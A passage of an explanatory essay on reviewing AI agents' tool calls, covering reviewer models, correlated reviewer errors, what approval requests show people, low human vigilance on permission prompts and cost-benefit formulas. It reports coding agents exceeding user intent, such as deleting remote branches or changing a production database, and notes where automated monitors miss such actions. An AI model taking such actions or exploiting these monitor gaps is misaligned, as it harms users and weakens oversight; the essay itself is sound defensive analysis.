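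As a share of failures, policy violations fell from 31% to 18% with the reviewer, but wrong tool choices rose from 19% to 22%. There were fewer failures overall, so if this breakdown describes the best configuration, wrong tool choices caused about 10% of all tasks to fail with or without the reviewer. The reviewer caught violations of the rules, which it could read in the conversation, much better than it caught wrong tool choices.

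A reviewer can also break a correct call. On BFCL, Ta and colleagues report that o3-mini corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and broke 11.7% of its correct responses, which they call a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. This ratio doesn't mean that the reviewer fixed three calls for each one it broke, because an agent that is right 91% of the time has far more correct responses than errors. At those rates, the reviewer would fix about 3 of every 100 responses and break about 11. Measured accuracy rose slightly, however, so the 11.7% can't be the rate for all correct responses.

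Review also took time. The average τ²-bench conversation went from 159 seconds to 384.

### Why a second model can repeat the mistake

The most detailed prompt in *Reinforced Agent* tells the reviewer to judge only from the conversation and the tool documentation. In the shop example, that reviewer would read "cancels an order" in the description of `cancel_order`, conclude that the refund was still due, and approve the second $25 refund. But it might well stop the $2,500 payment, because the prompt lists wrongly scaled units as an error and both tools' descriptions state their units.

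In a published FAMA run, a verifier made the same mistake as the agent it was checking. A user asked the agent to message Frank, and the agent gave the sender's name as "User". The verifier approved this call and a later one with the same name. The sender's name was Grace, but neither model had this information until the tool rejected "User" and the agent asked for the name.

Models can also make the same mistakes for reasons that have nothing to do with a shared description. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those with the same developer or base architecture. A standard formula shows how much this weakens a panel of reviewers:

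n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent reviewers that would provide as much evidence. With ten reviewers, a correlation of just over 0.2 reduces n_eff to 3.5, which is the figure *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports for ten models judging pairs of answers. In that study, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families provided about as much evidence as two independent judges on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

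None of these experiments involved tool calls, and no one seems to have published a measurement of how correlated reviewers' errors are on them. The correlation could be higher when every reviewer reads the same false tool description, because reading it carefully leads them all to the same wrong answer.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may therefore help more than adding reviewers. StateMirror, which could look up files, beat three model judges that had only a summary of the project. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026), the agent gathers such evidence itself. Before each change, it predicts the intended effect, lists specific ways that prediction could be wrong, and tests them against what it has already seen or with read-only actions. It makes the change only if these checks rule out all of them.

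Before issuing the second refund, the shop's agent might check the payment records, but only if it has a tool that can read them and suspects that the customer already has the money. Oh and colleagues conclude that agents have an underused ability to correct themselves, but self-review barely helped in Hamad and colleagues' experiment. New evidence, such as the payment records here, may explain the difference.

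### What a person needs to see

A person may know things that no model has been told, but the request for approval has to show them what the call puts at risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes by its coding agent that a clear request could have exposed. The table uses three of these mistakes and a common Git command as examples.

| The request must show | Example from coding | What the shop's request could say |
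|---|---|---|
| Operation | Asked to "clean up old branches", the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. | Send a refund in addition to the cancellation |
| Target | Asked to cancel "my job", the agent chose the job with the closest name. | Order 1042: $25 paid, $25 already refunded |
| Environment | The agent tried to change the structure of a production database. | Live payment account |
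| Reversibility | `git reset --hard` can discard work that nobody has saved. | The shop cannot recall the money |

The software should fill in these facts from the records. If the agent writes the request, it may say "refund $25 owed on a cancelled order" and pass its false belief on to the person. A raw command can be just as unhelpful. In the PocketOS case, most people would not have known from a storage volume's identifier that the volume held production data.

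### Approval without reading

People often approve requests without examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe.

An experiment in the same post is stronger evidence. During a coding study, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that classifies each command as safe or dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

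The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making the automatic reviewer the default.

Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

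This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving a call, but the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

### When is a review worth its cost?

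Asking about everything is expensive and seems to make people less attentive. A review is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability that the call is mistaken, r is the share of mistaken calls that the reviewer stops, L is the loss from a mistaken call, and c is the cost of a review. Suppose 2% of the shop's refund calls are mistaken, a reviewer stops 80% of those, and a review costs $2. For a $2,500 refund, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,500 = $40. That is more than the $2 cost, so the shop should have the call reviewed.

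| Call | p | r | L | Expected loss prevented | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 refund | 2% | 80% | $2,500 | $40 | Yes |
| $2,500 refund, reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 2% | 13.6% | $2,500 | $6.80 | Yes |
| $25 refund | 2% | 80% | $25 | $0.40 | No |
| `find_order` lookup | 2% | 80% | $0.10 | Less than a cent | No |

With a careful reviewer, the break-even point is a $125 refund. A mistaken lookup costs almost nothing by itself, and the shop can still review any large refund that results from it. The software should calculate the possible loss from the call itself, not from the agent's intended refund. If the agent confuses cents with dollars, a refund intended to be $25 could be much larger.

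False alarms add to the cost of review. If f is the reviewer's false-positive rate and D is the cost of wrongly blocking a call, the full cost per review is c + (1 − p) × f × D. If a reviewer wrongly blocked 10% of correct refunds and each wrongful block cost $5, the cost per review would rise from $2 to about $2.49.

The first number, p, is usually the least certain. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a benchmark in which agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs, but those rates are per run, not per call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used models' internal states to rank calls by risk. Errors were 2.9 to 15 times as concentrated in the riskiest quarter of calls, but each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these ratios are imprecise.

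Suppose the shop examines 200 past refund calls and finds four mistakes. The estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.8% to 5%. For a $2,500 refund, the review would then prevent an expected loss of $16 to $100, so it is worthwhile across the whole range. For a $200 refund, the range is $1.28 to $8, so the review may or may not be worthwhile. The shop should also count only the mistakes that its cheaper checks let through. If the refund rule already stops most of them, p is lower for the remaining calls.

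A business with enough traffic can measure how much review helps by sending a random share of calls to a reviewer. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with half of an agent's proposed calls on τ-bench's retail tasks. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could approve a call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. When the agent ran on GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes raised task success, but the effect of reviewing payment changes was unclear. When it ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls made almost no difference on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

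This method also counts the harm a reviewer does, because task success falls when the reviewer spoils a call. But task success isn't measured in money, so the shop would still have to estimate what each kind of mistake costs. Sawarni and colleagues compared many kinds of call without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the apparent benefits may be due to chance. They also tested only small agents and don't know whether review would help stronger ones as much.
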